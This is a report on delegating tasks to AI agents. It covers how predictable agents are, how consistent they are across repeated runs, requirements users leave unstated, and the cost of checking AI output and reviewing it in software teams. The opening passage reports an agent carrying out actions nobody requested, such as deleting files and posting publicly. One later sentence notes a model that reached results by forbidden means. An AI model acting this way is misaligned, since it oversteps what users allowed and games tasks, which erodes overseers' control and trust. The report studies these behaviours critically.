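| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Many travelers would be glad to have an assistant confirm their flight, and a person who agrees to a useful suggestion is exercising control. Without the call to the airport, the approval rate falls to about a third. That is still high for actions such as permanently deleting a file, although participants had no real money, messages or files at stake.

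Another group set general rules in advance for spending, deleting and similar actions. In this group, the agent carried out about 60% of the unrequested actions, mostly because participants had chosen to be asked each time and then said yes. Yan found that participants in every group reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between those who set rules and the others. In 1997 Shneiderman wanted interfaces to make users feel in control, and Maes said that users must never feel out of control. In this study, that feeling was a poor guide to how many unrequested actions the agent carried out.

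## Predicting what the system will do

People may not mind leaving the steps to an agent if they can foresee roughly what it will do. When they call AI systems unpredictable, they may mean any of three things, and familiar devices show that each can occur without the others:

- **The same request gives different results.** A music player on shuffle starts with a different song each time, but this confuses nobody.
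- **A small change in the request gives a very different result.** One wrong digit in a phone number reaches a stranger. But the same number always reaches the same phone, and callers know that every digit matters.
- **The user has no mental model from which to foresee the result.** Norman's refrigerator presumably responded the same way whenever he chose the same settings, but its labels misled him about what those settings would do.

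A language model can be unpredictable in all these ways at once, because a prompt leaves much of the output open. This makes it hard to learn from a bad result. If a model writes a stiff birthday message, the user can't tell from that message alone whether to send the same prompt again, change a word, or ask for a less formal tone because the model writes formally by default.

### Fixed meanings and routines

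Predictable interfaces let users repeat a sequence of actions to reach a goal, as Shneiderman noted in 1993. Suppose someone prepares a monthly sales report in a spreadsheet by sorting the rows by date, deleting the blank ones and adding up the third column. Commands such as "sort by date" do the same thing every month, so after a few months he can do the job without much thought, write down the steps for a colleague, or record them as a macro (a stored sequence of commands).

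Suppose a user asks a model each month to "tidy up the sales figures and total them". In March it deletes the blank rows. In April it also merges two customers with similar names, which is a mistake if they are different customers. The user can reuse the same prompt but has to check each month what the model did, and so will any colleague who takes over the prompt.

A user who wants a monthly job done the same way each time can ask the model for a script, check it once, and run it every month. The model then interprets the user's words only once. This works for jobs with fixed steps, but not for answering customers' emails, where the right steps depend on what each customer wrote.

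Varying interpretations matter less when a prompt is used only once. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, point out that a one-off prompt succeeds as soon as the user gets one satisfactory response, whereas a software developer's prompt has to work in many situations. A prompt that someone turns into a routine also has to work in many situations.

### Different routes to the same goal

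Predictability is different from reliability, which means reaching the goal every time. A taxi driver who always gets to the station but takes different streets each day is reliable, even though passengers can't predict the route. A printer that jams whenever someone prints double-sided is unreliable but predictable, so its owner can work around the fault.

Agents often vary the details of their work more than the overall procedure. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, using simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same input. To measure how similar two runs' tool sequences were, Yagubyan divided the number of changes needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, and another skips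 the contact, they differ by one step in three and score 0.67. The average score was 0.87.

The details varied more. Yagubyan scored pairs of runs by dividing the number of details they shared by the number of distinct details across the two. Two runs that invite Alice on the same date but give the meeting different titles share two details out of four, so they score 0.5. The average was 0.69, but it fell to 0.52 for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", so the agent's choices seem to vary more when the user leaves more open.

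A model also did better on tasks where it used similar tools each time, with 90.2% of runs correct, compared with 61.2% where its tools varied more. Variation in the details had no clear link to failure. The scoring partly explains this result, because it counted a run as incorrect if it missed a required tool but allowed many differences in wording. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old.

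Even when every route reaches the goal, the user may have reasons to care which one the agent takes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, discuss several:

- **Auditing.** A company that has to show it followed a procedure can't simply point to the right result.
- **Undoing the work.** It is harder to reverse a set of changes if the agent makes them in a different order each time.
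- **Cost.** In one of their illustrations, the same request takes three tool calls on one run and 47 on another, which makes it hard to set a budget.

Side effects are another reason. An agent might find a customer's new address in the company's records on one run and email the customer to ask for it on another. Both runs get the same address, but the second also sends the customer a message that nobody planned.

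In other cases the route doesn't matter, or variety is an advantage. A person who wants a museum's opening hours has no reason to care which page the agent read first. Rabanser and colleagues also note that a brainstorming tool should give different answers, and that an agent that can try several approaches may cope better with obstacles.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

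An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems where a test can identify a working attempt. A customer service agent has to get it right for every customer, so a better measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. If eight customers make the same request, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them gets the wrong result. The agent's pass@8, which is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is still almost exactly 1.

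A second agent has two tasks. It always succeeds at the first and succeeds 80% of the time at the second, so its average is also 90%. Its chance of eight straight successes is 1 on the first task and 0.8⁸, or about 0.168, on the second. Its pass^8 is the mean of these, 0.58. Because all its failures fall on the second task, its user can leave the first to it and watch only the second.

Researchers don't know an agent's true success rate, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs, Yao and colleagues' formula for one task is:

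`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If nine of ten runs succeed, both runs succeed in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.8.

An agent that always fails a task has a pass^k of zero, even though the user can predict the failure perfectly. Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that better reflects predictability. For a task with success rate p, they calculate (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A success rate of 90% gives 0.64.

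### How consistent current agents are

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. These are the results for five of the stronger models:

| Model | Average success | Tasks that always succeeded | Tasks that sometimes succeeded | Tasks that never succeeded |
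|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra succeeded every time on almost twice as many tasks. Astra also failed every time on 147 tasks, so its result was the same in all 20 attempts on about three quarters of the tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is therefore the better choice for someone who can recognize a failure, undo it and try again, while Astra would suit someone who wants to learn which tasks they can safely hand over.

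Under Yao and colleagues' formula, pass^20 is the number of tasks that always succeeded divided by 507. Astra scores 46% by this measure and GPT-5.4 scores 25%. Under Li and colleagues' formula, which also gives some credit for near misses, GPT-5.4 scores 31%. Some of the variation comes from the language model that played the customer, which worded its replies differently from run to run. The models ran at medium reasoning effort, so they might score higher at other settings.

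Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, using 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. Over two years, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster, and models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

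Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after that study, and their results on the business tasks suggest that consistency may be improving. But results from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which are also recent, varied on most tasks, so newer models aren't necessarily more consistent.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, just as it didn't in Laban and colleagues' split conversations. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever the model allowed it and still saw results vary. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and an agent builds its later steps on that word. According to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), small differences in what tools return can also lead an agent to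 take different steps.

Overall test scores hide much of this variation between runs because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out across hundreds of tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole test three times with two models, and their average success rates typically varied by only about one percentage point. But on a single expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A company that processes thousands of claims can plan around the average, but an employee with one claim can't rely on it because a single result may be far from the average.

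### Changes of wording

To measure sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task and compared accuracy on these with accuracy on the original. Many models did noticeably worse on the paraphrases, though the latest ones did somewhat better than earlier ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. A user might expect the opposite, since a person would understand "end my plan" as easily as "cancel my subscription" but might be stuck if the computer system went down.

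Laban and colleagues found only a small average loss when they reworded instructions as lists. These results are compatible, since the models and tasks differ. An average can also stay the same when some tasks change from success to failure and others from failure to success.

### Requirements that nobody states

Two prompts can ask for the same thing but leave out different details. Yang and colleagues studied what models do about requirements that a prompt omits. For example, a developer who builds a trip adviser may want it to mention visas but not say so in the prompt. If the adviser then doesn't mention them, a traveler may be turned away at the border.

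Researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. Programs and language models then checked whether the outputs met each requirement.

In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as putting a summary at the start, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather. Models missed these conditional requirements most often, and users are also likely to forget them because an ordinary example may never involve them.

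Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. Success rates varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when a requirement was unstated as when it was stated. A user who adds a sentence about tone may therefore find that the model stops doing something else it used to do without being asked.

Model updates cause similar trouble. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Ordinary software updates can also break routines, but developers often track such changes deliberately. AI companies sometimes update a model without clearly listing what changed, and they may not know every default that shifted.

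Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met 98.7% of requirements on average when the prompt stated only one. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Yang and colleagues had more success with software that tests which requirements a model already meets and leaves those out of the prompt. This suits a developer with test cases, but few people will run such tests before asking for travel advice.

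The percentages come from older models, and newer ones may infer more and follow longer lists of requirements. The study also didn't observe real users, and it used requirements that annotators considered important. But newer models still have to fill gaps with defaults from training, so an update can change what users get even if they didn't ask for the change.

### Foreseeing success and failure

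Users could cope with much of this variation if they knew when to expect it, but Subramonyam and colleagues argue that they lack an adequate mental model of an LLM. Even developers seem to misjudge what a prompt needs to include. In Yang and colleagues' study, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts when the prompt omitted them.

Experience with one kind of task may not help users much in predicting how the system will do on another. In Li and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 succeeded in 82% of attempts at retail tasks but only 41% at a bank's internal IT support tasks. Both involve looking up records, following a policy and making changes, so a user who had seen the model handle refunds well would probably expect it to handle access requests better than it did.

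An agent could partly make up for this by estimating its own chance of success. Rabanser and colleagues call this predictability, using the word more narrowly than this report does, and test two parts of it, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day may be well calibrated over a year, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

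Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The researchers asked for the estimate after the agent had finished, so it can help a user decide which results to check but not which tasks to delegate.

### Human assistants are unpredictable too

A manager who asks an assistant to write the same letter on two different days will get two different letters. Assistants also misread vague requests and forget things, but people have always delegated work to them, as Maes did to her mechanic.

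This is a good argument against requiring an agent to take the same steps every time. It also suggests that some of the tests set a high standard, since a human clerk who did the same 507 tasks 20 times would make mistakes too. A fair comparison between agents and people would have to measure the human error rate on the same tasks.

But people who delegate successfully usually know a lot about the person they rely on. After a few months, a manager knows that an assistant is excellent with travel and careless with invoices. If the manager corrects a mistake, the assistant will probably remember next time. The assistant also shares much of the manager's common sense and can use it to fill gaps in instructions. Yang and colleagues note that developers expect models to do the same, but a model that writes fluently about visas may still not mention them unprompted.

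Organizations also take steps to manage people's unpredictability. Banks give clerks forms, checklists and spending limits, and new employees usually get closer supervision until they have a record of good work. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone reviews its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who reads its code before using it, but unacceptable if it issues refunds without review.

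A user can build up the same kind of record with an agent by starting with small tasks and watching the results. But the record is less useful after a model update. The manager would notice if a new assistant replaced the old one, but a user may type the same request into the same application without knowing that a different model will answer it.

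## Checking whether the goal was met

A user who can't predict what an agent will do can still rely on the result if they can tell whether it is right. Delegation makes checking the result harder, because people learn a lot about a job by doing it.

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club prepares the annual accounts by hand. While typing in the receipts, she notices that someone has submitted the same one twice. She also learns what an ordinary month costs, so she would question a total that was far too low. If she gives the receipts to an AI model instead, she gets neat totals a minute later, but they may include the duplicate, and she has much less idea what they should be.

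Writers also check their work as they go. Subramonyam and colleagues draw on research that describes writing as a repeated cycle of planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing them. A person who states only a goal skips to the review and has to judge a finished text all at once. Similarly, Nielsen argues that people using graphical interfaces usually knew what had happened because they had taken each step themselves. He now considers evaluation the bottleneck, and warns of a "plausibility trap" in which people are tempted to skip the analysis because an answer looks authoritative.

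### The old gulf or a different one

Researchers disagree about whether this is the gulf of evaluation from 1985 or something else. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, treat it as a wider version of the same gulf. They study tools that design app screens from a written prompt. In one of their examples, a designer asks for a "professional dashboard" and gets a dark one. The designer can't tell whether the model took "professional" to mean dark, copied a common pattern or made an arbitrary choice, and has to work backwards from the screen to find out. A polished screen also makes it harder to tell an acceptable variation from a misunderstanding.

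Park and colleagues argue that the two gulfs then make each other worse. A designer who misunderstands the first result asks for the wrong change, and the next result is even harder to interpret. They cite research in which designers often gave up after a few rounds and started again.

Subramonyam and colleagues separate the intentionality gap from the old gulf because they think at least part of the problem lies with the user. If the user never formed an intention, a clearer display can't supply one, though it can make up for poor feedback.

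The treasurer could have either problem. She may want to know how much of the year's spending went on resurfacing the courts, but the report gives only a total. A breakdown would solve this. Or she may never have thought to separate the resurfacing from ordinary costs. In that case, she fully understands the report, approves it, and can't answer when a member asks why spending has doubled.

The 1985 definition is broad enough to cover both cases because it includes the user's judgment of the result. But Hutchins and colleagues' examples assume that the user has a fairly clear goal, such as making the water in a tank rise at a certain rate. Subramonyam and colleagues' distinction is still useful because the two problems need different remedies.

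The problems of expressing what you want and interpreting the result can also overlap. A breakdown by category might make the treasurer realize that members will ask about the resurfacing. Park and colleagues' system helps with both problems by turning a prompt into explicit design requirements and then showing how the finished screen reflects them. In a comparison study, users felt they had more control over both. Because the system helps with both, we can't tell from the study which problem was more serious. The study also relies on perceived control, which was a poor guide to what the agent did in Yan's study.

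### What a check involves

Pictures are often easy to check. Nielsen could see at a glance that he didn't like the space suits on his cowboy, because he only wanted a picture that looked right. But someone who needs a textbook diagram of the heart can't tell whether the valves are in the right place without knowing some anatomy.

Users can check code by running it and comparing what it does with what it should do. For example, someone who asked for a script to rename photos can try it on ten copies and look at the new names. A programmer can also write automatic tests. These take time to write and almost no effort to rerun, but they catch only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to test for.

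A summary of scientific literature is much harder to check. The reader can check one statement by opening the paper it cites, which may take a few minutes. But to find out whether the summary left out an important paper, the reader has to search the literature, which is most of the work they wanted to avoid. Spot checks are therefore better at catching false statements than omissions.

The outcome of advice may be impossible to check until much later. If a model recommends a pension plan to someone aged 40, they may wait 25 years to see how it turns out. Until then, they can check the fees and the tax rules. Even after 25 years, the result may not show whether the advice was good, because a market crash can make a good plan do badly and the person never sees how a different plan would have done.

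How to check a result depends on the user's goal as well as the type of output. A program that passes every test can still be hard to change later. If the user cares how the agent reached its answer, checking the answer alone isn't enough, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol got results by forbidden means.

### What checking costs

A simple model helps to show when a check is worth the time. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

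`expected cost = time to specify + time to check + (1 − p) × [d × repair time + (1 − d) × loss from a missed error]`

Here p is the chance that the result is correct, and d is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one.

Suppose the treasurer needs 60 minutes to prepare the accounts by hand, or 5 minutes to write a prompt. The model gets the accounts right 80% of the time. If she finds a mistake, repairing it takes 50 minutes. If she misses it and the members find it, the corrections and apologies cost her the equivalent of 300 minutes. She can spend 15 minutes comparing the report with the receipts, which catches 70% of errors:

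`5 + 15 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 300) = 45 minutes`

A 3-minute skim that catches 30% of errors brings the expected time to 53 minutes. If she doesn't check, the expected time is 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the accounts by hand. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model that is right 95% of the time.

| Approach | Expected minutes if p = 0.8 | Expected minutes if p = 0.95 |
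|---|---|---|
| Delegate and check for 15 minutes | 45 | 26 |
| Delegate and skim for 3 minutes | 53 | 19 |
| Delegate without checking | 65 | 20 |
| Do it by hand | 60 | 60 |

With the better model, the careful check takes more time than it saves, so it makes sense for the treasurer to check less. But if a missed error took 3,000 minutes to resolve, perhaps because it led to a tax investigation of the club, even the better model with the careful check would take about 67 minutes on average, and she should do the accounts herself.

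Under this model, delegating work like the literature summary can also take longer than doing it yourself. If the only full check is to redo the job, the user spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 60 on the check. Delegation then adds 5 minutes, even if the user can replace a bad result with the redone work at no extra time.

The model leaves out errors in work done by hand and false alarms from checks. A bigger problem in practice is that the treasurer doesn't know p or d. She might estimate p from experience, as long as nobody updates the system she uses. But d depends on the errors she missed, which she may never hear about.

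### Deciding how hard to check

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. They described 936 tasks they had used generative AI for. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically, for example by checking facts or the tone of an email, and whether AI had made this thinking easier or harder. The researchers used regression to relate the answers to features of the person and the task.

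People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Participants also said they spent less effort finding information and producing text, and more verifying the output and adapting it to their needs. Some said they checked less because they were short of time, or that they struggled to improve a response on an unfamiliar subject.

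In the cost model, confidence in the AI is the user's estimate of p. Users who estimate a high p can sensibly check less if they're right, but the survey can't show whether they were. The researchers didn't test the outputs for errors, so they don't know whether the confident users missed more of them. Easy tasks might also make people more confident and give them less to think about, in which case confidence wouldn't be the reason they thought less. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, treats the causal effects on critical thinking as a question researchers are still testing.

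Self-reports have limits too, but studying only the finished text isn't clearly better. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have thought hard before deciding that it needed no changes. A researcher couldn't see this from the text alone.

The finding about self-confidence fits Subramonyam and colleagues' theory, since people who can do a task themselves have a standard to judge the result by. It also suggests that people check least on the subjects where mistakes are hardest for them to notice.

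### What experts do with the AI's work

Experienced programmers working on their own projects should be unusually good at checking whether the goal was met. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and AI use was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task.

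Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Those who used the code editor Cursor with a subscription from the researchers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and writing the code himself.

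Screen recordings of 44 tasks show that developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, which is less than the 19 minutes added. So reviewing and cleanup probably don't explain the whole slowdown, especially since AI also reduced the share of time spent writing code and searching for information. But the 9% may leave out some checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

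The trial measured how long the work took, not how many errors the developers caught or missed. The researchers found the work similar in quality under both conditions, and other developers typically reviewed it before it went into the projects. The AI models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The developers also knew their code so well that AI was less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer.

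Their misjudgment of the time may be more relevant to other kinds of work. These experts read the AI's code closely, and their estimate of how the AI affected their speed was still off by 39 percentage points. Someone who judges by feel whether delegation saves time could easily make the same mistake.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

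METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot on those tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger. Time was also harder to record, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR reports no figures on checking, so even if the developers became faster, the follow-up can't show whether the AI made fewer mistakes or the developers spent less time looking for them.

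### More work than reviewers

Reading every line gets harder as the amount of code grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

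The company reached the target ten months later, and by then it was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Review of pull requests | Before the increase | After it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
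| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI reviewer examined it | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say. But it seems unlikely that reviewers gave twice as many changes the same attention as before.

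The loss of human review seems to result more from the total workload than from reviewers being more lenient with AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the merge.

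The obvious signs of bad code did not increase. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Much of the old human review may have caught little that an automated reviewer would miss, or defects may be building up that nobody has found yet. The study doesn't show which is true, because its measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. It covers one company with an unusually generous AI budget, where developers chose when to start using AI. It also has no record of how carefully developers checked the AI's work before asking a colleague to review it.

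Other figures are mixed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites the company Faros's data on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. This kind of data can't show that missing reviews caused the bugs.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI projects typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few people who submit many AI-written changes may account for much of the gap.

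### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Lee and colleagues count only the acceptance of incorrect recommendations as over-reliance. By this definition, someone who accepts a correct but mediocre speech hasn't over-relied on the AI, though they may have given the speech too little thought. The definition is also little help in judging whether a person's habits are sensible. In the cost model, a user with a very good AI and little to lose should sometimes skip the check, and will occasionally accept an error as a result. Skipping checks becomes a problem when someone checks less than the risk justifies.

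According to research reviewed in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), explaining an AI's answer doesn't by itself reduce over-reliance, and users often stop paying attention when the work most requires it.

Delegation may also make people worse at checking over time, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost skills they no longer used. After five years of delegating the accounts, the treasurer may no longer recognize a suspicious total. If the share of errors she catches in her 15-minute check falls from 70% to 40%, the expected time for the job rises from 45 minutes to 60, as long as it used to take by hand. By then, she would probably need more than an hour to do it by hand.

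This is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes an MIT Media Lab study that compared people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. The researchers measured electrical activity in the writers' brains and found weaker signs of memory formation, mental control and creativity in those who used ChatGPT. This suggests that people do less mental work when a model does part of the writing. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare how well people write without AI before and after a long period of using it.

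*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) raises a similar concern, that people often accept AI-written text with few changes and so miss the practice of building an argument. Lee and colleagues' survey can't confirm or rule this out because it didn't follow anyone over time.

Few treasurers can still add a long column of figures quickly in their heads, but this hardly matters because calculators almost never get the sum wrong. Losing a skill matters more when a language model takes over the task, because the user may need that skill to find the model's mistakes.

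### Cheap checks and their limits

Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two, without knowing how the solver found the numbers. When checking is this easy, the user can accept an unpredictable model, throw away its failures and ask again. If the treasurer had a one-minute test that caught 95% of errors, her expected time would fall to about 19 minutes.

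For some programming tasks, software tests come close to checking automatically whether the goal was met. Formal proofs do the same for parts of mathematics, since a computer program can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The reader then doesn't have to trust the proof's author or follow every line.

But somebody still has to decide what to test. Suppose a programmer asks for software that sorts a list of names, and tests only whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is the one the mathematician had in mind.

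Becker and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, agents often got the main function of a change right but left out documentation, important tests or the project's required formatting. A test of the main function would have passed work that the project's maintainers would not have accepted.

A second AI model can check things that are hard to put into a test. The treasurer could ask one to compare every entry in the report with its receipt, a task that might bore a person after the first 50. Automated checkers sometimes do better than people at this sort of work, as one did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

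A second checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two models check a treasurer's accounts and each misses 30% of the mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the mistakes get past both. If they miss the same mistakes, perhaps because both misread the same smudged receipts, 30% get past both, and their agreement makes the treasurer more confident in a wrong total. She can't tell which is the case without checking some entries herself.

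The second model's output also needs checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers, and 89% said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The results didn't support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the larger number of changes. This finding is only a correlation, and the paper's interviews suggest that heavy workloads may lead people to adopt AI review.

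A second model also can't check the report against wishes the treasurer never expressed. It can compare the report with the receipts and her prompt. But if she didn't mention that members would want to see the cost of resurfacing the courts, it may well approve a report that leaves it out.

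## Interfaces that combine stated outcomes with direct controls

Most people who state outcomes to a computer do it by typing into a chat window. Designers have started to add brushes, editable plans and other controls alongside the text box. These give users back some of the ability to steer, predict and check the computer's work that they lose by delegating. These controls may be a temporary fix for weak models, or people may always want them.

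### Replacement or combination

One argument for replacing commands is that users need them only because a conventional program can't turn a goal into steps. If a model can do that, a screen full of buttons is mostly a list of things to learn. Another is that buttons exclude some people who could speak a request but can't easily move objects around a screen. Maes also argued, using her car as an example, that a better interface doesn't help someone who doesn't want to do the job. And as models make fewer mistakes, users will have fewer reasons to step in.

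This argument works best if people use controls mainly to correct errors. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found other reasons when they watched 12 people use an agent that shares its web browser with the user. Participants often took over the browser because the agent was slow or had made a mistake, and a better model would make this less necessary. But some had reasons that even a perfect model wouldn't remove. They wanted to make a choice themselves or enter sensitive information, and one wanted to look at something outside the task.

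On the hybrid view, people will keep using both stated outcomes and direct controls. They will describe what is easy to describe, such as "every invoice from March", and use direct controls for what is easier to show, such as where a chair should stand. In 2023, Nielsen expected such a mixture. The hybrid view doesn't require controls for every task, since someone who asks when a museum opens needs only the answer.

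### Pointing at the answer

Hutchins and colleagues begin their 1985 paper with an analyst who plots two columns of numbers and sees that the points form two clusters. They imagine the analyst circling one cluster and using those points, the output of the first graph, as the input to another graph or test.

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman use the term "inter-referential input and output", which they credit to Draper, for interfaces in which an expression in the input can refer to one in the output, and vice versa. They consider this crucial to the feeling of working on the things themselves. Conversation lacks it because people can't operate on a remark.

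Suppose a family asks a chatbot to plan a week of dinners and then wants to swap Tuesday's curry with Thursday's pasta. They have to describe the swap, and the chatbot writes a new list. It may move the wrong dish if there are two pastas, or change Monday's dinner as well. If each meal were a card on a calendar, the family could swap the two meals by dragging their cards and leave the others where they were.

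A good model will nearly always get this swap right. The problem is worse with pictures, where it is hard to say which petal of a flower should change, and with long documents, where the user has to reread everything to find out what else the model changed. When Park and colleagues had 14 practitioners design app screens through a chat interface, five described changes spreading to parts they hadn't mentioned. One asked for a change to the top of the screen, and the buttons at the bottom changed color.

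### What an interface can add to a prompt

*Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for comparing interfaces that combine prompts with direct controls. In plain chat, a person writes a prompt and an AI model produces an artifact, such as a picture or code. In a conventional graphical program, the person acts on the artifact directly. The framework joins these two paths through an "augmented instruction", which combines the prompt with information from the user's actions.

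One example is a creative director who wants a stylized portrait for a magazine cover, with high fashion and artistic lighting. Besides typing this request, he could use the interface in several other ways.

| What the director does | What it adds to the typed prompt |
|---|---|
| Chooses a style or type of lighting from a menu | More exact words |
| Sketches the outline of the portrait | A drawing that shows where things go |
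| Draws a necklace on a finished portrait | The edited picture itself |
| Moves a slider for "high fashion" after seeing the result | A different weight for part of the prompt |
| Picks the style and length of a headline that the system suggests | A structured follow-up request based on the picture |

Shen and colleagues sort designs by whether the user acts before or after the model runs, and by whether the action applies only to the prompt or to an existing artifact. They find 12 recurring patterns. This classification doesn't show which designs work best, but it separates two kinds of help. A menu of styles helps people who lack the right words. Drawing directly on the portrait also lets them use the output in the next input, as the analyst did with the cluster of points.

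### Turning prompts into tools

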